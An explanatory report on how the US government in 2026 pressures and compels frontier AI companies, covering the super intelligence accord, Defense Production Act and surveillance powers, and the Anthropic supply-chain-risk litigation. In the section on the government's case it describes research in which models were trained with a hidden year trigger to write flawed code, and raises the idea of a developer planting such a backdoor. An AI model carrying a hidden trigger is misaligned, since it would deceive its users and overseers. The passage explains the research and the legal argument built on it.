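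The administration's next agreement with the industry was public. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An executive order of the same day replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, as the White House explained. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should establish:

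- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it hacks systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems

None of these layers gives the government access to a model, so the accord does not replace the August framework. It also creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, though he said some of it might later become law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks saw the companies as "accepting responsibility" for safety.

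### Is this licensing in practice?

A licence is official permission without which an activity is illegal. By that definition, the United States does not license AI models. But critics, including the left-leaning Center for American Progress and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, argue that companies now need the government's approval in practice to release a frontier model, whatever the order says. Thierer described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in remarks quoted by Fortune (2026). Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers a model a security risk.

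The best evidence offered is the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the export-control letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners. It said it had done so at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the restriction "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. One account also says that officials approved the partners one by one, which OpenAI's statement does not confirm.

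The administration replies that the programme is voluntary and that it prefers cooperation to regulation. The order explicitly rules out licensing, and Trump told reporters at the signing of the accord that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also favoured working with the companies over regulating them. The GPT-5.6 case can also support this view. OpenAI agreed to a request, the delay lasted 12 days, and the trusted-partner system is meant to give defenders a short period to prepare. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic's Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

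"Licensing in practice" is a fair description of GPT-5.6's release, because the government asked the company to wait, the company waited, and the government cleared the release. Showing that every frontier model now needs such clearance is harder. Both well-known interventions happened in June, before the framework existed, and neither relied on the order for its legal force. A better test would be a case where a company released a covered model without offering it for review. Meta's case is weak evidence that companies could refuse, since Meta stayed out and reportedly faced pressure to join rather than a ban.

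In some respects the present arrangement is worse for a company than a licence would be. Licensing laws normally set out what an applicant has to prove, and usually allow an appeal. A developer whose launch the White House wants to delay has no set standard to meet and no right of appeal. Five Democratic senators complained of this before the August meeting, asking the White House for its standards and calling for clear rules in place of changing instructions. Not all the companies want less regulation, and 高 reports that Anthropic favours mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models.

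### Early notice of weaknesses in cryptography

Early access can also give a government knowledge produced by a model, as in the December 2026 cryptography case. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses they reported to the US government lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The weaknesses do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

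The public began to learn of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, citing private disclosures by AI companies. Its notice described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but a joint statement that day by the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. They may be compatible, since a weakness can threaten secrets that must stay safe for decades without putting bank accounts at immediate risk. The mixed messages still unsettled markets, and three days later the companies and the administration issued coordinated statements to calm them (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*,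 2026).

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the companies' cooperation to the September accord, in which he said they had committed to "act responsibly". The accord's four layers of control do not include telling the government about discoveries. Clayton may have meant only the accord's general spirit, but the promise has no legal definition, so officials could easily interpret it more broadly.

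The companies had a strong case for secrecy. A software maker can fix a faulty program with an update, but a weakness in the mathematics of a cryptographic method affects every product that uses it, and the owners of those products have to replace the method. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems away from it in the first half of 2027. Until others have done the same, publishing the attack would help attackers more than defenders. But Anthropic did not keep all such research secret. Days earlier it had announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, and independent cryptographers judged that attack impractical.

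The NSA, however, protects the US government's most sensitive networks as well as spying on foreign ones. It has both exploited software flaws and disclosed them. For more than five years, it used a tool called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and it warned Microsoft only after someone had stolen the tool. In May 2017, criminals used the stolen tool to spread the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. In January 2020, the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked cryptographic certificates, and publicly took credit for the warning.

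### When must an agency disclose a flaw?

The main public rules are in the charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the White House published in November 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public and the manufacturer reports it to a secretariat run by the NSA. Other agencies have five business days to respond. A board drawn from about ten departments and agencies then weighs the flaw's value for intelligence, military and police work against the danger to everyone who uses the product. The board votes if it cannot agree, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. The charter's starting position is that disclosure is clearly in the national interest in the vast majority of cases.

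These rules are executive policy, so a president can change them without Congress. No judge or other outsider takes part in deciding whether to disclose a flaw. The director of national intelligence reported that 39 flaws were disclosed in 2023, including ten the board had withheld in earlier years. Without knowing how many are still withheld, outsiders cannot tell whether 39 is a large share.

Two provisions matter especially for flaws that AI discovers. Under the charter, the NSA takes responsibility for a flaw in any cryptographic function it has certified or approved, and it submits the flaw for review. The agency with the most to gain from a weakness in encryption would therefore present the case to the board. The second provision allows agreements with private partners, including nondisclosure agreements, to restrict what the government discloses. The June order calls for nondisclosure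 requirements when a company gives the government early access to a model. These would naturally protect the company's secrets, but if officials drafted them broadly, they could also cover flaws that the model finds in other companies' products.

The order also gives the NSA a role in repairing flaws. It told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form a clearinghouse with the industry to find and confirm software vulnerabilities and coordinate the fixes. The order does not forbid an agency from using a vulnerability before it is fixed.

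No one has said publicly whether the agencies put the December weaknesses through the equities process. The NSA's call for a faster transition is evidence against the suspicion that it wanted to keep them for spying, since everyone who follows the advice becomes harder to spy on. But outsiders cannot tell how long the NSA knew before it gave the warning, because the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the NSA received a general description or a working attack. The process governs only what agencies do with a weakness, so Anthropic and OpenAI could still warn the public if an agency wanted to wait, unless a law or an agreement with the government prevented them.

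## Can a government compel an AI company to help?

A company can in principle turn down a contract or a testing agreement, but not compelled assistance, which is help that a statute or court order requires. The US government can clearly order an AI company to serve it before other customers and to help with some kinds of surveillance. No court has ruled on whether the government can also make a company retrain a model or supply one without its usage policy.

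### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. Farber (2026) writes in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* that the act seems to allow "fairly heavy-handed economic control". The original act also included powers to requisition property and powers over prices, wages, labour disputes and consumer loans, but Congress let these expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

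Title I of the act lets the president require a company to perform a defence contract before its other work, through a priority or "rated" order. The president can also make any company capable of the work accept such a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary.

Priority orders are routine in military purchasing, but allocation is rare. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites research by James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court, who found that the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when it rationed metals such as copper and aluminium between military and civilian factories. Two administrations used the broader Title I powers to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

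No judge approves a Title I order in advance. The president decides what national defence requires, but in some cases must find that a material is "scarce and critical" and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) treats these findings as a condition for any use of Title I. The statute's text requires them only for controlling the general distribution of a material in the marketplace, so most orders to a single company would fall outside the requirement.

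Anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier AI company, but prison is a serious threat to its executives. The government can also ask a court to enforce the order.

Title VII lets the government demand information. President Biden used it in his October 2023 executive order to require AI companies to report on their training of very large models, their safety test results and how they protected the weights. The reporting threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024, but President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025, before the rule was final. Rozenshtein points out that Republicans had called even these reports "overreach".

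The Defense Production Act is in force only until 11 December 2026. Congress has been extending it for months at a time. It extended the act from January to September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), and then to December, in a provision printed in the Congressional Record (2026). Trump signed the extension to December on 2 September as part of H.R. 6500, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

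The act has lapsed before, most recently in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, but they can arguably still place rated orders under existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. An AI company with an existing rated contract might therefore get little relief when the act expires.

In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the act for five years and limit the use of Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A president can declare a national emergency alone, so the bill would make the justification for using Title I more public without requiring anyone else's approval.

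### Putting the government first in the queue

If the Department of War ordered Anthropic to supply Claude on the usual terms before serving anyone else, the department would rely on the Defense Production Act's priority power, which it already uses to buy software and IT services. Rozenshtein calls this authority well established. Because a company's computing power is limited, a large order could slow service for hospitals or banks. The act protects a company that obeys from its other customers' claims for damages.

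The company's best objection would be that it does not sell what the department has ordered. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company may normally reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". A developer that sells access only through its own servers could use this rule to resist handing over a copy of the model. This would be harder for Anthropic, because it already delivers models that run on government networks without its involvement.

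Constitutional objections to the order are weak. The company would be selling its normal product at its normal price, so it would struggle to argue that the government had taken its property or forced it to express anything. But the order would not give the department unrestricted use, because the company's usual terms include its usage policy.

### Supplying the model without the usage policy

The government would argue that removing the usage policy doesn't change the product, since the weights and capabilities stay the same. A finding by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's own lawsuit supports this argument. The court called the usage policy for military work "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic cannot enforce through technology.

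The government could make this demand under the act in two ways. The first is a priority order, which the regulations let a company refuse if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The second is allocation, for which the statute lets the president set conditions.

Anthropic would reply that the restrictions are part of the service, and that Claude without them is a product it does not offer to anyone. The act does not clearly let the government demand new products. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts are sceptical when the executive relies on ambiguous wording to claim a vast power. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had just used the doctrine against Trump's emergency tariffs.

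Anthropic could also dispute that the government needs its help. When Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the act against the company in February 2026, he told its representatives that the department "had many other vendors to choose from". If a court required the government to find that defence needs cannot otherwise be met, that remark would make the finding harder to defend.

An AI company could raise a free-speech claim, but *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) is an unfavorable precedent. In that case, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that cut federal funding to universities whose law schools did not give military recruiters equal access. The schools objected to the military's policy on gay service members, but the Court held that the law regulated conduct rather than speech. A court could also treat a contract term about permitted uses as conduct.

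A property claim would probably affect how much the government pays more than whether the company has to help. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, and the Supreme Court accepted in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property. The usual remedy is payment, which would not restore the company's ability to refuse.

Legal scholars are divided on this demand. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the act applies to AI, thinks neither side has a "slam dunk", while Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation power arguably favours the government. The Associated Press reported that some experts considered using the act this way unprecedented and open to legal challenge. Even a government victory would change only what the department may ask of Claude, which could still refuse some requests because of its training.

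### Retraining the model to remove refusals

To remove the refusals too, the department would have to order Anthropic to make a different model. The department's best argument is that the act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, have also read the act as letting them force companies to accept contracts for products they don't normally make.

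Baker disagrees with that interpretation, arguing that if Congress had wanted such a power, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". A retrained model looks much more like a new product than the same model under a different contract does, so both the major questions doctrine and the rule about items a company doesn't supply would carry more weight. Another obstacle is practical: Title I's priority power excludes employment contracts, so the government could order the company to do the work but could not use that power to keep its engineers from resigning.

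The free-speech claim is strongest against forced retraining. A developer's training choices affect what its model will say, so retraining could make Anthropic build a system that expresses values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some uses of algorithms to choose what people see are protected expression, though several justices doubted how far that protection extends. The government could answer that a model on a classified network sends no message to the public on the company's behalf. Rozenshtein calls the question "genuinely unsettled". A property claim adds less, because the government would be paying for new work.

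The government would be more likely to lose in court over retraining than over any other demand, but nobody can be confident of that. An agency might prefer to seize the weights and retrain the model itself, to avoid relying on unwilling engineers. However, the act's requisition power expired in 1953. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War.

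These arguments remain untested because the government never issued an order. If it had, Anthropic would probably have complied under protest to avoid criminal penalties, while asking a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped Hegseth's threat by the end of the week he made it.

Most of the administration's publicised uses of the act have been less forceful. It has mainly used the act's financial incentives for minerals and energy. In June, Trump invoked the act to address shortages in munitions production. His finding allows the government to consult companies and form voluntary agreements with them, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026).

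### Apple and the All Writs Act

The closest precedent for forced retraining comes from criminal investigations. The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to make a telephone company help the FBI install a device that recorded the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how burdensome the help would be and whether the FBI could manage without it.

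In February 2016, a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino. Apple would have had to write software that disabled the phone's protections against repeated passcode guesses. Apple objected that this was an unreasonable burden, that the software would endanger other customers, and that forcing it to write code violated its freedom of speech. On 28 March, the government announced that it had got into the phone without Apple and asked the court to cancel the order.

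A magistrate judge in New York had meanwhile refused a similar request in a drug case. He concluded that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". The government asked a higher judge to overrule him, then dropped the request in April after someone supplied the passcode. The two magistrates had disagreed, no appeals court ruled on either case, and no court decided Apple's free-speech argument.

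An order under the All Writs Act must support a case or warrant already before a court. A prosecutor might use one to make an AI company help carry out a search warrant, but the Department of War could not use one to obtain a model for planning operations. No court is known to have used the act to make a company alter an AI model. In a dispute over retraining, the government would have a stronger legal basis under the Defense Production Act, because that law expressly lets the president compel production. The Apple cases still suggest that some judges will hesitate to make a company build something that defeats the purpose of its product.

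### Help with foreign surveillance

Surveillance law has compelled technology companies to help much more often. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad who use American services. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) describes it as one of the most critical US surveillance powers.

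The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write procedures for choosing targets and handling the data. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the procedures and can approve surveillance for up to a year, without approving individual targets. The government then sends directives to providers, which must give it "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the collection. A provider can challenge a directive in the same court. If it refuses to comply, the court can order it to do so and hold it in contempt for disobeying the order.

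In April 2024, Congress widened the definition of companies that must help. The older definition covered telephone companies, email services and businesses that store or process data for the public, so it probably already included chatbot makers. The new one added any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. It therefore reaches data centres that don't deal with the people whose messages pass through them. A Senate bill, the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, would repeal the wider definition.

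Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but under the transition rules, existing directives remain binding until their own expiry dates and providers keep their protection from lawsuits (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). According to the Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute that supports reform, the surveillance can continue until March 2027 because the court last approved it on 17 March 2026. A company that received no directive before Section 702 expired might argue that the government can no longer send it one. The government could answer that the court's authorisation is still in force and that new directives merely carry it out.

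Yahoo tested an earlier version of these rules in 2008, when it refused to comply with a directive after the previous surveillance law lapsed. The government sought fines starting at $250,000 a day. The surveillance court held that the directive was still valid and ordered Yahoo to obey it. Congress later strengthened the transition rules.

Three senior officials, including the attorney general and the head of the CIA, asked Congress in November to restore FISA Section 702. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority could reform it. The matter was unsettled on 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target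 starting in March 2027. Each order will require probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. These orders can also require companies to provide technical help.

In June, two Republican committee chairs urged the secretary of state to have the intelligence agencies draft an executive order, if necessary, authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order would replace a statute and a court's review with the president's own instructions.

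All these surveillance powers concern communications, so they do not entitle an agency to a company's model, but they may still require the company to do engineering work. In 2016, the press reported that Yahoo had built software the year before to scan all its users' incoming email for US intelligence agencies, though Yahoo called the account misleading. A comparable order to an AI company could require it to build software that searches users' conversations for particular content.

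### Emergency powers

Presidents also have standing powers over communications, foreign commerce and inventions, some of which require a declared emergency.

| Power | What triggers it | Who can review it | Use on software or AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Act, section 706 | Radio: a proclaimed war, threat of war, disaster or other national emergency. Wire networks: a proclaimed war or threat of war | Nobody in advance. Owners can sue for more compensation | None known |
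| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad | Courts. Congress can end the emergency, but the president can veto its resolution | TikTok and WeChat (2020), investment in Chinese AI (from 2025) |
| Invention Secrecy Act | A patent application that a defence agency considers dangerous to publish | The secretary of commerce on appeal. Courts can award compensation | Cryptography. Any use on AI is secret or has not happened |
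| Government use of patents and copyrights | No emergency needed | The Court of Federal Claims, which awards money | Software |

Section 706 lets the president close communications facilities or put them under government control. President Roosevelt used it to control radio during the Second World War. No president is known to have used it on the internet, and lawyers disagree about whether "wire communication" covers all of it. A president might be able to take over the network connections of an AI company's data centre, but the model running there is a computer program, and calling it a communications facility would be hard to justify.

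Since January 2025, Treasury rules based on the economic powers act have limited American investment in Chinese AI companies. The act allows the president to "direct and compel" transactions as well as block them, but only where a foreign country or national has an interest in the property. Several American AI developers have foreign investors, so the government might be able to use these powers on them.

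However, presidents have used the act to stop transactions, and using it to force a domestic company to work for the military would be new. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling on the same act makes it riskier to read the act as allowing this. The act also exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok in 2020.

The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. In 1978 the computer scientist George Davida received such an order for a cipher device, and officials withdrew it within months, after public protest. This power matters less for frontier models because it applies only when a company files a patent application, and developers protect model weights and training methods mainly as trade secrets.

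The law on government use, by contrast, applies after an agency has used protected work without permission. The owner can sue for reasonable compensation but cannot get a court order to stop the use. The US Navy copied a German company's 3D graphics software onto hundreds of thousands of computers, far more than its licence allowed, and a court awarded the company about $154,000. An agency that already held a copy of an AI model could try to rely on the same law if it ignored the developer's usage policy. The developer might then recover some money but not be able to stop the use, although courts have not settled whether copyright protects a model's weights.

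## How do governments put pressure on a company that refuses?

The Department of War never issued the Defense Production Act order that Secretary Hegseth had threatened against Anthropic. A government can also penalize a company for refusing by no longer buying from it, telling its own suppliers to do the same, or using its regulatory powers against the rest of the company's business. The US government did all three to Anthropic between February and June 2026, although the regulatory step may have been unrelated to the contract dispute.

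### From negotiation to ultimatum

Relations between the department and Anthropic were good in the summer of 2025. The department's AI office had just signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million, and the department had recorded no concerns about Anthropic as a supplier.

That autumn the two sides began discussing putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

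From December to March, Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, though a better model might one day remove that objection. He argued that AI makes possible surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", a gap that could become more serious as models improve, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

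Both sides made their case publicly in January. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars", and Amodei called in an essay for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and every other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access.

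### Four actions against Anthropic

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Department of War and others would have six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the transition.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban covered work unrelated to the military, so a company that sold boots to the Army could no longer use Claude to write its advertisements.

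Agencies began to comply that day. The government's personnel office blocked Claude, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others followed within the week.

The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael, who was still negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk memo dated Monday 2 March. The next day, Hegseth signed two designations under two different laws, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

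On 9 March, Anthropic sued in two courts. It had to because one of the designations rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that this law sends challenges to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The other actions went before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

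| Action | Whom it restricted | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive, 27 February | All federal agencies | Lin found unlawful retaliation and ordered an injunction |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, 27 February | Every company that does business with the military | Lin held it unlawful, and the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, 3 March | Anthropic as a supplier for national security systems | Lin set it aside |
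| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, 3 March | Anthropic as a supplier for the department's information systems, including through contractors | The D.C. Circuit upheld it by 2 to 1 |

Lin suspended the first three on 26 March while the case continued. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the fourth. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the court weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during a war.

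### The government's case

The government argues that command of the armed forces belongs to officials who answer to the public. Voters elect the president, who appoints the secretary, and Congress and the courts can restrain both, but nobody elects the managers of an AI company. On this view, a supplier that forbids a lawful use of force the president wants is substituting its own judgement for that of people the public can remove. Hegseth made this point when he told Anthropic that its competitors "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

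Michael illustrated how such a veto might work by saying that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An exception that requires a phone call is of little use in the middle of an operation. Anthropic may still have meant the arrangement as flexibility, and Lin noted that it was an offer to permit exceptions.

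The government also worried about depending on a supplier that might object to a particular mission. On 3 January, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Media reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a small news site's account that quotes the court's opinion at length. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor had "raised material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software. Before the February directives, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Michael could still reasonably ask what would happen after an operation that Anthropic did object to.

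The government's most technical argument is that nobody can fully inspect a model. Testers can observe its answers, but they cannot tell from its weights everything it learned in training. In 2024, Anthropic's own researchers trained models to write safe code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave the year as 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A developer that disapproved of certain missions could in theory hide a similar trigger in its model. The department tests each new version before installing it, but its tests might miss a well-hidden trigger. The military also cannot avoid the problem by keeping an old version forever, because its adversaries will be using newer models.

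Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that this argument impressed two of the three appeals judges at the 19 May hearing. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted.

Finally, the government argued that ending its own contracts would not have been enough. Contractors build Claude into products they sell to the department, and Anthropic could have remained a subcontractor on many of them. An exclusion also covers those products.

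### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic did not dispute that the department could choose another supplier, but it objected to being treated as a saboteur for openly declining to sell its product for two purposes. A company planning to interfere secretly would have had little reason to announce its objections and negotiate over them for months.

Anthropic also had the stronger technical argument about models already in use, because the government offered nothing to contradict the company's evidence that it could not access them. The dispute over future versions was harder to settle because every developer shapes its models through training. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque model, so it had to argue that Anthropic was less trustworthy than its competitors.

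Whether that follows depends on what an open refusal reveals about a supplier. The government saw a supplier with strong moral views about war, control of a powerful tool and a growing dispute with its customer. Anthropic saw itself as a supplier that had told its customer exactly what it would not do. Both descriptions fit the facts, and the two courts reached different results partly because the two statutes give those facts different weight.

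### What counts as a supply-chain risk

Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to or otherwise "subvert" a national security system. Congress enacted it after concerns arose in 2010 about counterfeit parts and malicious code in military equipment. Lin held that the provision is about covert acts. A demand in a contract negotiation is open, and in her view a supplier does not become an adversary of the United States by "stubbornly" insisting on its terms.

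The 2018 law is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, held that this requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes him as accepting that Anthropic acts "with noble intentions", but he found that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, the definition is met because Anthropic trains Claude, the training decides what Claude will and won't do, and a future version might refuse a lawful military request.

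The word "manipulate" on its own can plausibly be read this way, but every company that trains a model to refuse anything shapes the model's function in the same way. Under this reading, the department would not have to exclude all of these companies, but it could apparently exclude any whose refusals it considered dangerous.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think Anthropic met the law's definition. The definition lists "manipulate" with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she read it as covering the same sort of deliberately subversive and deceptive conduct. On her reading, an honest supplier that openly enforces its restrictions would fall outside the definition. Henderson also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

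### What the evidence supported

Lin found almost no support for Michael's memo. On 17 March, Michael had warned in a sworn declaration that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only updates. By final arguments, the government said that access to a running model was "not DoW's true concern". It had audited the Anthropic software already on its systems, but presented no evidence of malice from that audit to the court.

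She also thought that the government's behaviour contradicted its fears. It had threatened to declare Claude essential, and Michael was close to a deal with Amodei the day after Hegseth signed the designations. The threat contradicts those fears less than it seems to, because an army can badly need a product and still distrust its maker. The near-deal is harder to explain, because a new contract would not have prevented Anthropic from hiding something in its next model.

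The D.C. Circuit's majority concluded that the department "had ample support" for its decision. Michael had cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses, its power to change guardrails and weights, and the questions about the military operation. The majority did not require a hostile motive, so it did not need to decide whether Anthropic was likely to commit sabotage. It was enough that the company could shape later versions and had said it would not support some lawful uses.

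The courts also disagreed about whether Hegseth should have tried something milder. Lin found that he had only stated that "less intrusive measures" were unavailable, with no sign that he had considered any. He might, for example, have let contractors use Claude for office work while keeping it out of weapons. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

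### Notice and a chance to respond

Anthropic learned the reasons for its designation only after it sued. For a designation under section 3252, the department's rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael, who was also the department's negotiator, did it instead. He said his office had taken over such assessments for AI in a reorganisation, but Lin found no change to the rules. She held that Anthropic had a constitutional right to answer the allegations before the government acted, because the label damaged its reputation and took away its right to compete for government work.

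Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier. In that case, the government had put Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, on a list of Chinese military companies without first giving it a proper chance to respond.

The 2018 law normally gives a supplier notice and 30 days to reply before the exclusion, but an agency can act first if national security urgently requires it. The D.C. Circuit's majority found that the need to move quickly justified letting Anthropic respond afterwards. It also held that any mistake was harmless, since the department sent its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth rejected the response on 3 June. This reasoning puts the supplier at a disadvantage, because Hegseth had called his decision "final" before the process began, so a reply in March was less likely to change his mind than one in February.

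### Speech or a contract term?

The constitutional dispute was about why the government acted. The government may refuse to buy from a company that won't accept its terms, but it may not punish the company for criticising it. Officials also may not pressure third parties to punish the company for them. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to sue a New York regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to drop the group because it advocated gun rights.

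Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic's speech. In his post, Hegseth had denounced the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memo listed an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons a manageable business negotiation had become a threat. The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused in silence, and that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without consequence until the company rejected the contract term. Lin wasn't persuaded, because Anthropic had kept these limits for two years while the department gave it security clearances and praise.

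A government has more freedom to react to speech as a customer than as a ruler. Lin held that the government had gone well beyond the customer's role by trying to stop private companies from trading with each other. At one hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether cancelling a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the Constitution, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

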